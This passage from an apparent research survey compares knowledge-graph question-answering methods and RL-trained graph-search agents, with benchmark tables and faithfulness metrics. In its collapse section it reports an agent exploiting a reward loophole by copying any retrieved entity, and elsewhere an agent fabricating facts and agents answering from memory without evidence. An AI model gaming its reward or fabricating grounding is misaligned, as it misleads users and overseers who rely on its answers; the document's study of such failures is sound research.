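| SubgraphRAG | 78.2 | 79.1 | 1.3 | 200 |
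| RoG | 67.5 | 54.7 | 24.0 | 72 |
| GCR | 56.6 | 40.7 | 27.2 | 6.5 |
| Think-on-Graph | 53.0 | 32.8 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 41.7 | 36.1 | 37.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 31.4 | – | – | – |

Even SubgraphRAG missed about a fifth of the facts it needed, and the two agents missed about two thirds. The systems rank very differently on the older test sets. On CWQ, the published scores are about 75% for GCR and Plan-on-Graph and 63.5% for SubgraphRAG. These scores come from separate papers and partly from different language models (Plan-on-Graph used GPT-4), but the reversal is too large to ignore. Cattaneo and colleagues attribute it to the older sets' faulty items and simpler questions, on which GCR and Plan-on-Graph do well.

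The methods ran with their usual settings, which favours some of them. SubgraphRAG returned 200 triples and GCR fewer than seven. GCR was also limited to two hops, although almost a third of the questions need more. Building its prefix tree for longer paths took too long, even on graphs of at most 30,000 triples.

Smaller models do worse with the same kinds of method. In *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best system tested on GTSQA was a trained agent with 4 billion parameters. It answered 50.5% of the questions correctly and retrieved 58.6% of the supporting triples.

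### Recall matters more than precision for strong readers

SubgraphRAG had the lowest precision in the comparison but the highest hit rate. Its precision could hardly have been higher, because it retrieved 200 triples per question and a test question has about three supporting triples on average, which limits precision to about 1.5%. GPT-5-mini was evidently able to find the useful facts among nearly 200 irrelevant ones. It could not make up for missing facts, so the selections from GCR and Plan-on-Graph helped it less, even though they contained a smaller share of irrelevant facts.

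This depends on the model that reads the triples. With the older GPT-4o-mini reading the same triples from SubgraphRAG, RoG and GCR, SubgraphRAG's hit rate dropped from 78.2% to 61.6%, while GCR's dropped only from 56.6% to 49.9%. SubgraphRAG's lead over RoG shrank from 11 points to 4. GPT-5-mini kept improving as SubgraphRAG passed on more triples, up to 500, but weaker models levelled off earlier. Precision therefore still matters with a small model, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B in the earlier tests of RAPL.

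Hit rates don't penalize wrong answers, so they could exaggerate the benefit of a large selection. This problem seems minor with GPT-5 as the reader. In the tests by Georgiev and colleagues, SubgraphRAG had a hit rate of 84.3% on GTSQA and an F1 of 81.6%, well above RoG's F1 of 74.0%.

Cattaneo and colleagues also grouped the test questions by structure and compared the groups' average scores. Recall of supporting triples had a correlation of 0.97 with the hit rate. Some of this may be because difficult structures lower both numbers. But recall of the triples was a clearly better predictor than whether the retrieved facts included the answer, the measure researchers had to use when they had no lists of supporting triples.

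### Questions that join several topic entities

A set of facts can contain the answer without showing that it is the answer. This happens most often when a question combines conditions on several topic entities. One GTSQA question asks which genre the painter Johan Georg Schwartze shares with a painting by Alexander Ivanov in the Russian Museum. Four triples support the answer, landscape art. One gives this as Schwartze's genre. The other three link the painting *Water and Stones near Palazzuola* to Ivanov as its creator, to the Russian Museum as the collection that holds it, and to landscape art as its genre.

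The question does not name the painting, so a system has to find the one item connected to both Ivanov and the museum, and then look up its genre.

Plan-on-Graph searched from all three topic entities but did not find the painting they lead to. GCR explored only Schwartze and returned two genres, landscape art and portrait, but no fact showing which one the painting shares. SubgraphRAG found the painting and both of its connections but missed the triple for its genre. In all three cases, the retrieved facts included "landscape art", and GPT-5-mini still answered incorrectly. Think-on-Graph also explored only Schwartze, and it reached its maximum depth without finding enough evidence. RoG retrieved all four triples, along with about 65 others, and was the only one of the five methods to lead to the right answer.

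All the methods did badly on questions with three or more topic entities, even when the answer was one hop from each of them. One example is "Which Thai singer from Suphan Buri plays the guitar?" Thailand and the guitar each have very many neighbours in the graph, and the singer is one of the few entities they share with Suphan Buri. An agent or path retriever usually follows paths from each topic entity more or less independently. It has no good reason to keep this singer when it processes a list of guitarists, and may well drop the name before it reaches Suphan Buri.

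A formal query handles such questions more easily because it can state all the conditions at once. In UltRAG, a system proposed by Georgiev and colleagues, GPT-5 receives the names of the graph's relations and writes a query that joins the conditions with "and". A graph neural network then executes the query approximately, giving each entity a probability of meeting the conditions, so a missing triple or a slightly wrong relation does not automatically rule out the right answer. GPT-5 picks the final answers from the 50 most probable entities.

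UltRAG's hit rate on GTSQA was 92.7%, compared with 84.3% for SubgraphRAG, 76.5% for RoG, 64.7% for Think-on-Graph and 60.8% for GCR, all with GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 46.4%. When the researchers executed the same queries exactly, as a database would, the right answer was less often among the top ten candidates. UltRAG's score shows that it finds the right entities, but it passes on candidate answers rather than triples, so the reader doesn't get the facts that would justify them.

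### Stopping too early, and meeting something new

Plan-on-Graph's behaviour on the warbler question was typical. It did as well as Think-on-Graph or better on one-hop questions, but much worse on multi-hop ones, even those with a single topic entity. Cattaneo and colleagues inspected the facts it had retrieved and found that it often stopped because the language model wrongly judged the evidence sufficient. Plan-on-Graph's main safeguard is that it can return to candidates it passed over, but it checks whether to do so only after the model has judged the evidence insufficient, so the safeguard can't correct this error.

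The trained methods have trouble with material missing from their training questions, but which material causes trouble varies by method. RoG has to generate the names of relations, so it does poorly when a question needs one it has not learned. GCR does better because its prefix tree offers only relations that exist near the topic entity. On the warbler question, the tree led GCR to "endemic to", which RoG could not produce. SubgraphRAG also handles new relations well because it compares the text of each triple with the question, and "endemic to" is close in meaning to a question about where a bird lives. It ranked the three supporting triples 5th, 8th and 9th.

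SubgraphRAG does worse on unfamiliar question structures, and RoG did better on most of them. SubgraphRAG did particularly poorly on questions that require another hop after two paths meet, such as the one about the genre of Ivanov's painting. Its training questions included almost no examples of this structure. RoG predicts a sequence of relations from each topic entity without using the question's overall structure, so an unfamiliar structure affects it less.

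### Why shortest paths mislead

GTSQA also makes it possible to check the shortcut that most retrievers rely on in training, which is to treat the shortest paths from the topic entities to the answer as the evidence. Consider the question "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" The supporting triples form a path of three hops:

Gregory the Illuminator → *child* → St. Vrtanes I → *child* → St. Husik I → *canonization status* → saint

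But Gregory was a saint too, so the graph contains a path of one hop:

Gregory the Illuminator → *canonization status* → saint

A labelling program is given only the starting point, Gregory, and the answer, "saint". It labels the one-hop path between them as evidence and all three supporting triples as irrelevant. The labels therefore have a recall of 0 out of 3 and a precision of 0 out of 1. Training on them rewards a retriever for ignoring the word "grandchild". The retriever would get this question right but fail on any family where the grandfather is a saint and the grandchild is not.

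The true path may not be among the shortest, and even when it is, there may be many others of the same length. Both problems get worse with distance. The table shows averages for GTSQA.

| Hops | Supporting triples that lie on a shortest path | Shortest-path triples that are supporting triples | Number of shortest-path triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91.0% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 89.8% | 52.7% | 19.6 |
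| 3 | 54.7% | 29.6% | 46.3 |
| 4 | 27.5% | 13.3% | 100.4 |

The shortcut does almost no harm on one-hop questions. On four-hop questions, though, a retriever would learn from about 100 triples per question, roughly 87% of them wrong, and most of the right triples would count as irrelevant.

These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because some shorter paths are also good evidence. For example, GTSQA's path from the Dutch village of Nieuw-Weerdinge to its country goes through the municipality of Emmen, but the graph also links the village directly to the Netherlands. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o-mini all the shortest-path triples and checked whether it could still answer. Its hit rate fell sharply as the number of hops increased, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly from the supporting triples.

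They then trained three retrievers on each kind of label and averaged the results over three training runs. One of the retrievers, SR, is an older method that predicts a path one relation at a time. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers.

| Retriever | Hit rate, shortest paths | Hit rate, supporting triples | Triple recall, shortest paths | Triple recall, supporting triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 45.3 | 51.8 | 23.7 | 30.2 |
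| RoG | 64.2 | 67.5 | 46.4 | 54.7 |
| SubgraphRAG | 75.1 | 78.2 | 75.4 | 79.1 |

Training on the supporting triples raised the hit rate by about 3 points for RoG and SubgraphRAG and by 6 for SR. All three 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The gains came almost entirely from questions with more than one hop. The precision of RoG's selections also rose, from 10.0% to 24.0%. Better labels therefore help only a little, about as much as in the tests of RAPL, where GPT-4o chose the labels. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest that stronger readers benefit more from better labels. The evidence is mixed, since SubgraphRAG gained 3.1 points with both GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and RoG gained more with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model.

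### Without a prepared graph

In all these GTSQA results, the systems received the correct topic entities, and the small graphs prepared for the retrievers always contained the supporting triples. Georgiev and colleagues removed these aids in stages. They first sampled larger graphs, with up to 30,000 entities, around the correct topic entities. Then they had the systems identify the topic entities themselves, with no guarantee that the sampled graph would contain the evidence. Finally, they repeated this second test with the full Wikidata, which has 116 million entities. The table shows hit rates on GTSQA with GPT-5.

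| Conditions | SubgraphRAG | UltRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared graph, correct topic entities | 84.3 | 92.7 |
| Larger sampled graph, correct topic entities | 74.0 | 90.8 |
| Larger sampled graph, system finds the topic entities | 71.8 | 85.7 |
| Full Wikidata, system finds the topic entities | 58.6 | 72.9 |

SubgraphRAG's score fell about 10 points when it had to pick the facts out of a larger graph, and another 13 when it moved to the full Wikidata. It was trained on the reduced version, so the last row tests it on an unfamiliar graph. UltRAG handled the larger graph well but was more sensitive to errors in entity linking. On the full Wikidata, it scored 86.7% when given the correct topic entities and almost 14 points less when it had to find them itself.

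## What changes when an agent is trained to search the graph?

Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph use a language model without further training, and on GTSQA they found only about a third of the supporting triples. Researchers can instead train the model to choose which relations to follow and when to stop. The trained models are usually small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Most of the training recipes have two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example searches that end in the right answer. It is trained only on the agent's own steps, so for the Van Gogh question it learns to request Zundert's relations but not to predict what the graph will return.

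The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model now runs its own searches, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring searches more likely. The model can find routes that were not in any example, such as a way back from a wrong turn.

### Comparing searches for the same question

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. For each training question, the model makes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random. GRPO then gives each attempt i an advantage, which measures how much better its reward R was than the group's average:

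Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Suppose the model tries the Van Gogh question four times. One search reaches Amsterdam and receives a reward of 1. The other three end in wrong answers and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful search has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. Each failed search has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

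Training then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the successful search and lowers it for those in the other three. To keep the model from changing too fast, training also caps how much any token can contribute to an update and penalises the model for moving far from a reference version, usually the one it started from.

If all four searches fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a coding model almost never succeeded, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens within 30 training steps. One reason to begin with imitation is that the model then sometimes succeeds, which gives the algorithm both successes and failures to compare. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model often collapsed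 suddenly when reinforcement learning came first, but trained smoothly after an imitation stage.

### KG-R1: four actions and a reward for every turn

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced KG-R1, which skips imitation and still trains stably. It starts from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, and has four actions:

- list the relations that lead out of an entity
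- list the relations that lead into an entity
- list the entities that an outgoing relation leads to
- list the entities that an incoming relation comes from

None of these depends on a particular graph's vocabulary. An agent that looks up relations before each hop needs two actions per hop, so KG-R1's limit of five turns suits questions with one or two hops.

KG-R1 avoids the problem of all-zero groups by rewarding more than the answer. Each turn earns 0.5 for a well-formed message and 0.5 for a query that returns valid results, and the last turn can earn another 0.5 for the format of the answer. The search as a whole earns 1 for a correct answer and 1 if a correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved facts. The score for turn t combines the two kinds of reward:

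Gₜ = rₜ + λR

where rₜ is the turn's own reward, R is the reward for the whole search and λ is a weight. KG-R1 calculates the advantage for each turn, using the mean and standard deviation over all turns in the group. A turn with a misspelled relation therefore gets a lower advantage than the other turns in the same search. Without the turn rewards, the hit rate fell from 82.8% to 69.3% on WebQSP and from 65.3% to 52.0% on CWQ.

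The developers also tried PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate how good each step is. The hit rate on CWQ fell to 35.7%, and the agent learned to fabricate the facts it was supposed to retrieve. In one example, it listed Barack Obama and Elon Musk among the directors of *Inception*. This version also lacked the turn rewards, so it is fairer to compare it with the 52.0% that GRPO reached without them.

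The table compares KG-R1 with methods that used Qwen3-235B, a model almost 80 times its size. ReKnoS is an agent that groups similar relations and searches them together. RoG used its own trained planner, with Qwen3 only as the reader. The token counts are averages per CWQ question.

| Method | WebQSP hit rate | CWQ hit rate | All tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 81.7 | 48.9 | 1,218 | 252 |
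| Think-on-Graph | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5,389 | 803 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 79.1 | 44.7 | 10,177 | 549 |
| ReKnoS | 84.7 | 65.6 | 2,678 | 684 |
| KG-R1 (3B) | 82.8 | 65.3 | 3,206 | 311 |

KG-R1 roughly matched ReKnoS on CWQ with a far smaller model. The paper emphasises how few tokens KG-R1 generates, but in total it used more tokens than ReKnoS and over twice as many as RoG. It saves compute mainly because each token takes much less compute to process. Some competitors also scored lower in the KG-R1 paper than in their own. Plan-on-Graph's score on CWQ, for example, was 30 points below its original result with GPT-4.

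The hit rate is also lenient. When asked which film Mike Jefferies wrote and Nick Cannon starred in, KG-R1 named four films, one of which was right.

Another concern is that KG-R1 searched a small graph for each question. Its developers had built this graph outwards from both the topic entities and the correct answers, so it was guaranteed to contain the answer. This seems to have made little difference. *GraphWalker* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) ran the published KG-R1 model on the whole of Freebase, where it scored 82.1% on WebQSP and 66.8% on CWQ, though it may have helped that the lists of relations were filtered before the agent read them.

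### Does the skill carry over to another graph?

A trained KG-R1 agent can be connected to other data without further training. The version trained on WebQSP averaged 77.5% on four new test sets this way, ahead of Plan-on-Graph with Qwen3-235B at 76.0% and Think-on-Graph at 68.0%.

But this average gives each question equal weight, and 5,000 of the 7,333 questions come from T-REx, a set of questions about single Wikidata facts, such as Albert Einstein's occupation. KG-R1 did best there, with 83.4%. On QALD-10, a set of handwritten Wikidata questions, it scored 42.0%, compared with 57.8% for Think-on-Graph. If each test set counts equally, KG-R1's average is 65.8% and Plan-on-Graph's is 69.3%. KG-R1 can search a graph it has never seen, but the evidence that it does so better than a large prompted model comes mostly from simple questions.

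KG-R1 did better against a smaller prompted model. In tests for *Clearing the FoG*, Sun and colleagues found that KG-R1 with a 4-billion-parameter model answered 45.4% of QALD-10 questions correctly, compared with 32.2% for Think-on-Graph with GPT-4o-mini.

### Search-on-Graph-R1: a teacher that knows the route

*Search-on-Graph-R1* trains Llama 3.1 8B to use the same single search tool as Search-on-Graph, which involves no training. It puts much more effort into the imitation stage than other methods do. The example searches come from a teacher model, Qwen3-235B, which is given the SPARQL query for each training question. For "What is the state capital where the major export is Apple trees?", the query already contains the route from the apple tree, through an extra node, to Washington and then Olympia, so the teacher only has to turn that route into searches of Freebase. On CWQ, 96% of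 the teacher's searches ran without errors and ended in exactly the reference answer. The developers kept those as examples for Llama, which is never given the queries.

The developers also changed the tool to accept several entities at once. Freebase might return dozens of extra nodes for an actor's film roles, and the small model often looked up only a few of them.

For reinforcement learning, a search earns nothing unless it uses the tool at least once, ends in the right format and gives exactly the correct set of answers. If it meets these conditions, its reward depends on the number of searches n:

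reward = max(0.3, 1 − 0.05 · max(0, n − T))

The developers set T, the number of searches allowed without a penalty, for each dataset. If T is 5, an answer after eight searches earns 0.85.

The paper describes this penalty as a tie-breaker between correct attempts, but GRPO can give it a larger effect. Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct and earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.85. The standard formula divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies this small difference and gives the first three an advantage of 0.58 and the slow one −1.73. Training therefore discourages the slow but correct search three times as strongly as it discouraged each failed search in the earlier example.

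The finished agent scored 91.7% on WebQSP, 88.7% on CWQ and 90.0% on GrailQA. It scored 13.6 points higher than the untrained Search-on-Graph with GPT-4o on CWQ, but only 0.4 points higher on WebQSP and 3.1 on GrailQA. The agent's scores come from three separate models, one per test set, although all three sets use Freebase.

Part of the gain on CWQ may come from learning patterns specific to the dataset. The audit by Zhang and colleagues showed that many CWQ items are faulty. The teacher follows the dataset's queries even where they do not match the question, and the student learns from the results. A prompted agent that interprets such a question correctly would be marked wrong.

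### GraphWalker: practice on random walks

Xu and colleagues generate many of their training questions automatically. A program walks at random through Freebase for two to five hops, or finds an entity where paths from two starting points meet. It uses only relations from CWQ's training queries but combines them in new ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a question for each path without naming the entities in between. For example, a path from the BYU Cougars basketball team through its location to a time zone becomes "In which time zone is the BYU Cougars men's basketball team located?" Another model scores the questions, and the program discards those below 9 out of 10.

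The agent first imitates 15,000 searches along these paths. It then imitates 6,000 searches in which GPT-4o-mini answers real CWQ questions, sometimes after recovering from a dead end. The last stage is GRPO with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise.

With Qwen2.5-7B, GraphWalker scored 79.6% on CWQ and 91.5% on WebQSP. The WebQSP score is weak evidence of transfer, because CWQ's training set overlaps heavily with the WebQSP test questions. Xu and colleagues present it as transfer because they trained only on CWQ questions. Better evidence of generalisation comes from a new test set with question structures that the random walks did not contain, where training on the walks raised accuracy from 55.3% to 63.5%.

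GraphWalker and Search-on-Graph-R1 differ in how much each training stage contributed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CWQ.

| Training | Search-on-Graph-R1 | GraphWalker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 40.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 63.0 | 70.6 |
| Imitation only | 86.1 | 68.3 |
| Both | 88.7 | 79.6 |

Reinforcement learning after imitation added 11.3 points to GraphWalker but only 2.6 to Search-on-Graph-R1, probably because Search-on-Graph-R1 had better examples to imitate. Its teacher had the route to each answer, while GraphWalker's teacher, GPT-4o-mini, answered only 63.4% of the CWQ test questions correctly with the same tools. Having more examples also leaves less for reinforcement learning to improve. When Search-on-Graph-R1 learned from only 2,700 CWQ questions instead of 8,700, reinforcement learning added 7.8 points.

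The order of the examples also mattered. When Xu and colleagues mixed both kinds into a single imitation stage, GraphWalker's score dropped to 70.2%, about the same as with no imitation.

Reinforcement learning shortened the searches in Search-on-Graph-R1 but lengthened them in GraphWalker. Search-on-Graph-R1's average number of searches per correct answer fell from 2.68 to 2.28 on WebQSP and from 4.98 to 4.80 on CWQ, while GraphWalker made more tool calls and did more checking. This difference fits their rewards, since only Search-on-Graph-R1 penalises extra searches.

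### Rewarding the path, or giving the agent better tools

A reward for the answer alone treats a lucky guess like a sound search. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, add a reward for the reasoning path:

reward = F1 of the answers + α · (correct triples mentioned / all correct triples)

The weight α sets how much the path counts. The correct triples come from much the same process as RAPL's training labels, with Gemini 2.5 Flash filtering out paths that do not fit the question.

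A triple counts as mentioned if both its entities and its relation appear anywhere in the model's reasoning. They don't have to appear together, so a model could get some of this reward by naming many entities and relations. Like the reader in a retrieval-based method, the model works only from facts that another program has put in its prompt, and doesn't query the graph itself. Sun and colleagues' FoG, by contrast, rewards an agent for the supporting triples it retrieves.

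Explore-on-Graph with Llama 3.1 8B had a hit rate of 92.8% on WebQSP and 86.6% on CWQ. GPT-5, given the same graph and instructions, had 86.1% and 74.1%. The *Search-on-Graph-R1* paper claims a lead of 6.1 points over Explore-on-Graph on CWQ, but it lists Explore-on-Graph's result as 82.6%. The lead falls to 2.1 points if we use the 86.6% that Yan and colleagues reported for Explore-on-Graph, and the two systems had different access to the graph.

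*GraphScout* (Ying, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the tools as well as the training. Its agent can write Python programs that query the graph in Cypher, a language similar to SPARQL. It can also look up entities by approximate meaning, which helps when a name in the question does not match the graph exactly. With one program, the agent could follow all 97 Best Actor winners to the directors they worked with, or count them. KG-R1 would have to look up each winner separately.

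GraphScout needs no existing set of training questions. A strong model explores the graph with the same tools, writes questions and answers, and records the entities it passed as clues. A small model then learns from these questions. Its reward depends mainly on the answer and, to a lesser degree, on the clues. On graphs from five subject areas, a trained model with 4 billion parameters beat prompted agents that used much larger models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Max, by 16.7% on average. Ying and colleagues report that it used about a tenth as many tokens, and that models trained on one subject area also did well on others.

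### Why training can suddenly collapse

An agent learns whatever earns reward, which may not be what its designers wanted. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on CWQ with the same four actions as KG-R1 but gave the agent less help. It saw entities only as Freebase codes, and a failed query returned an empty list.

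The researchers tried seven reward designs. When they rewarded only the answer, the agent stopped producing validly formatted answers and scored zero. Another design added rewards for valid queries and for using correct relations. The agent then made one query per question, always for outgoing relations, the only action that never returned an empty result. It answered 32.5% of the questions correctly, but a correct answer contained an entity that the graph had returned in only one of 3,531 cases.

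A third design rewarded the agent for using what it retrieved. Part of the reward was the fraction of queries that returned an entity which then appeared in the answer. At first, the share of questions that the agent answered correctly with a retrieved entity rose from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 training steps. Within the next 50 steps, both this share and overall accuracy, which had been 39.5%, fell to zero. The average number of queries per question dropped from three to one. All four training runs, each with a different random seed, collapsed in this way.

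Sun and Kazakov suggest that the agent found a loophole in the reward. If it makes three queries and uses a result from one of them, the fraction is one third. If it makes a single query, copies any entity from the result and stops, the fraction is 1, even if the answer is wrong. The total reward was highest just after the collapse, when almost every answer was wrong.

They then tested two changes on smaller samples. Requiring two different successful queries before the agent could earn this part of the reward prevented the collapse for the full length of three runs (300 to 400 steps). Replacing the empty lists with plain-language error messages did not prevent it in either of two runs. The second result fits poorly with the paper's broader argument that graphs are hard to learn from because failed queries return so little information. That may explain why the agent learned slowly, but the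 loophole better explains this collapse.

KG-R1's retrieval reward does not have the same loophole. The agent receives it only if the correct answer is among the retrieved facts, so copying a wrong entity earns no retrieval reward.

*RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents in games and similar tasks, found that agents trained with reinforcement learning also often collapsed into repeating fixed phrases. The rewards within a group tended to become more alike before the average reward dropped, which can serve as an early warning. Sun and Kazakov found their agent's peak performance because they tested it every 50 steps. Their most accurate version first learned to imitate 14,082 successful searches by an earlier version, then stayed stable at about 40%. That is half of GraphWalker's score with the same base model and test set, though GraphWalker had richer tools and better examples.

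### When is training worth the cost?

Terrenzi and Ayvaz point out that trained agents are now the most accurate on WebQSP and CWQ. These agents can also run on modest hardware. KG-R1 takes about 6.4 seconds per question on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU.

The savings come mainly from a lower price per token, since training does not necessarily reduce the number of searches. On CWQ, Search-on-Graph-R1 made at least as many searches as the untrained Search-on-Graph with GPT-4o. A trained agent still has to read the relations and triples its tools return.

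Training adds a cost before the first question. KG-R1's training took four H100s and 400 steps. Each step had 128 questions with 16 attempts each, which makes about 820,000 practice searches. Search-on-Graph-R1 used eight of the larger H200 chips, as well as four H100s for the teacher and a private copy of Freebase. The number of questions needed to recover such a cost is

break-even = cost of training / saving per question

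Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $3,000 and that each question costs 12 cents with a large prompted model and 2 cents with the trained one. Training pays for itself after 30,000 questions. A company whose customers ask thousands of questions a day would reach that number within weeks, but a research group with a few hundred questions would do better to prompt a large model.

Training data can be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Like Faico, Search-on-Graph-R1 depends on training questions with SPARQL queries, and it needs a few thousand of them. KG-R1 needs only questions and answers. GraphScout generates its own questions and answers, but this takes many calls to a strong model, and the agent can learn from errors in the generated questions. When Xu and colleagues left out the quality filter for GraphWalker's questions, accuracy on CWQ after imitation training fell from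 68.3% to 46.2%.

Ordinary updates to the graph should not require new training, but moving an agent to a new graph is harder. Terrenzi and Ayvaz say that agents such as GraphWalker and Search-on-Graph-R1 have to be retrained for another graph or another base model. The results of KG-R1 and GraphScout suggest that retraining is not always necessary, but KG-R1's drop in performance on QALD-10 is a reason to test an agent on questions from the new graph before relying on it. Retraining also means repeating the initial training each time a better base model comes out, whereas the user of a prompted agent can just switch models.

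## Does a correct answer rest on evidence from the graph?

Many trained agents earn their reward mainly for the final answer, so a search that misses half the evidence can earn as much as a complete one. Sun and colleagues, who developed a trained agent called FoG, illustrate the problem with a question about an airline. It flies the Embraer 195, and its base is an airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. Four triples support the answer:

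- Margaret Kenyatta → *father* → Jomo Kenyatta
- Jomo Kenyatta International Airport → *named after* → Jomo Kenyatta
- Kenya Airways → *airline hub* → Jomo Kenyatta International Airport
- Kenya Airways → *item operated* → Embraer 195

Three agents gave the correct answer, Kenya Airways, so their answers count equally toward a hit rate. FoG retrieved all four triples in nine queries. Plan-on-Graph retrieved only the triple about the aircraft, which other airlines also fly, and supplied the airport from memory. Think-on-Graph found the father, but none of the triples it collected over four rounds mentions the airline.

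### Five meanings of "faithful"

Researchers call a system faithful on the strength of quite different findings. The table separates five claims, using the Van Gogh question.

| Claim | What it means here | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The stated path exists | Every triple the model writes is in the graph | Look up each triple |
| The answer is correct | The model answers "Amsterdam" | Hit rate or F1 |
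| The search reached the answer | Amsterdam is among the entities the graph returned | Search the record of returned entities |
| The retrieved triples support the answer | The system retrieved the whole chain from Van Gogh to Amsterdam | Compare the retrieved triples with the known supporting triples |
| The stated reasoning produced the answer | The model would answer differently if the chain led elsewhere | Change the facts or the chain and see whether the answer changes |

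A system can satisfy one of these claims and fail the others. Constrained decoding, for example, guarantees only that the path exists. Sun and colleagues describe a path that exists but doesn't establish the answer. For the question of which town Justin Bieber grew up in, the path goes from Bieber to Canada and from Canada to Waterloo. Both triples are true, but the same reasoning would lead to any other town in Canada.

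Studies of knowledge graph question answering seldom test whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. Testing this requires an experiment, while checking the other claims requires only a comparison with the graph or with labels.

### Supported answers and evidence coverage

Sun and colleagues define a supported answer by means of the question's formal query, ℓ. If y is the correct answer and T(τ) is the set of triples that the graph returned during search τ, the triples support the answer when

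y ∈ SPARQL(ℓ, T(τ))

In other words, a program runs the query on the retrieved triples as if they were the whole graph, and the correct answer is among the results. Evidence coverage is the same as the recall of supporting triples, here for a single search τ:

coverage = |T(τ) ∩ S*| / |S*|

S* is the list of supporting triples that comes with the question.

The Van Gogh question has three supporting triples. Suppose an agent retrieves the painter's birthplace, Zundert, and the capital of the Netherlands, Amsterdam, but skips the triple that places Zundert in the Netherlands because the model can supply that fact without the graph. Coverage is then 2/3. The answer is correct and the search reached it, but the retrieved triples do not support it because none of them links Zundert to the Netherlands. If the agent also retrieves the missing triple, coverage is 3/3 and the evidence is complete.

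Full coverage guarantees support, but both formulas can underrate a sound search, because triples that are not on the list can also support an answer well. Suppose the agent goes from Zundert to the province of North Brabant and from there to the Netherlands. A person would accept this route, but the coverage would still be 2/3. The query would also fail, because it requires a single step from the town to its country.

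Average coverage also does not show how many answers have complete support. An average of 60% could mean that an agent found all the evidence for six questions out of ten and none for the other four, or some of the evidence for every question and all of it for none. Sun and colleagues define supported answers but do not report how common they are.

### What the agents had retrieved when they answered

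The table shows their results for four agents on GTSQA, the test set with verified supporting triples. Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph used GPT-4o-mini, and the two trained agents used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Correct answers | Search reached the answer | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph | 39.33 | 35.70 | 25.38 |
| Think-on-Graph | 42.36 | 50.99 | 37.34 |
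| KG-R1 | 47.73 | 61.41 | 54.05 |
| FoG | 50.52 | 65.34 | 58.64 |

Plan-on-Graph answered more questions correctly than it reached the answer to. Even if it was right every time it reached the answer, some correct answers are left over:

39.33 − 35.70 = 3.63% of all questions

3.63 / 39.33 = 9.2% of its correct answers

Plan-on-Graph answered 638 of the 1,622 test questions correctly, and about 59 of those answers never appeared in anything the agent read. The true number is higher if it also read the correct answer to some questions it got wrong.

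The same subtraction gives no such minimum for the other agents, because they retrieved the correct answer more often than they gave it. KG-R1 failed to give an answer it had retrieved on at least 61.41 − 47.73 = 13.68% of the questions, and FoG on at least 14.82%. Although KG-R1 had learned to search by reinforcement learning, it also failed to retrieve 100 − 54.05 = 45.95% of a question's supporting triples on average.

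Another way to measure grounding is to record which step of the program produced each answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) does this with a score called the Knowledge-Grounded Rate. An answer earns 1 point if it comes entirely from graph queries, 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and the model chose among them from memory, and 0 if it comes from the model's memory alone.

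On CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini, the average was 30.3% for Think-on-Graph, 37.1% for Plan-on-Graph and 69.1% for the system that Liu, Zhou and Wang propose. It improves on their earlier Chain-of-Relations, which relied on the model's memory to identify American directors and might wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British. The new system looks up nationality in the graph through a second chain of relations, and uses the model's memory only if that search fails.

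Without any graph, GPT-4.1-mini has a Knowledge-Grounded Rate of zero, although its F1 on WebQSP was still 47.7%.

Liu and colleagues also multiply the rate by F1 to get a combined score, Faithful-F1. This score can mislead because it is the product of two averages. Suppose a system answers one question wrongly from the graph and another correctly from memory. Both averages are 50%, so Faithful-F1 is 25%, even though no correct answer came from the graph.

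### FoG: write the question around the evidence

To reward an agent for finding evidence, the training program must know which triples count. Finding them for an existing question is laborious, because there may be many paths to the answer and someone has to check each one. Sun and colleagues start from the triples instead. The airline question can illustrate the process:

1. A program samples a small part of Wikidata around the future answer, Kenya Airways.
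2. A teacher model, Kimi-K2, writes a one-hop question with this answer, such as which airline is based at Jomo Kenyatta International Airport. It also writes the formal query and lists the supporting triples.
3. An agent that uses the same model replaces a name in the question with a description, such as "the airport named after Jomo Kenyatta", and adds the triples behind the description to the list. It can then replace "Jomo Kenyatta" with "Margaret Kenyatta's father".
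4. A program executes the query. It discards the question if there are too many answers, or if fewer topic entities would identify the answer just as precisely.

The answer stays the same at every step while the list of supporting triples grows. The process started from 20,000 entities and produced 6,588 usable questions with one to three hops, using about 17.5 calls to Kimi-K2 for each question kept.

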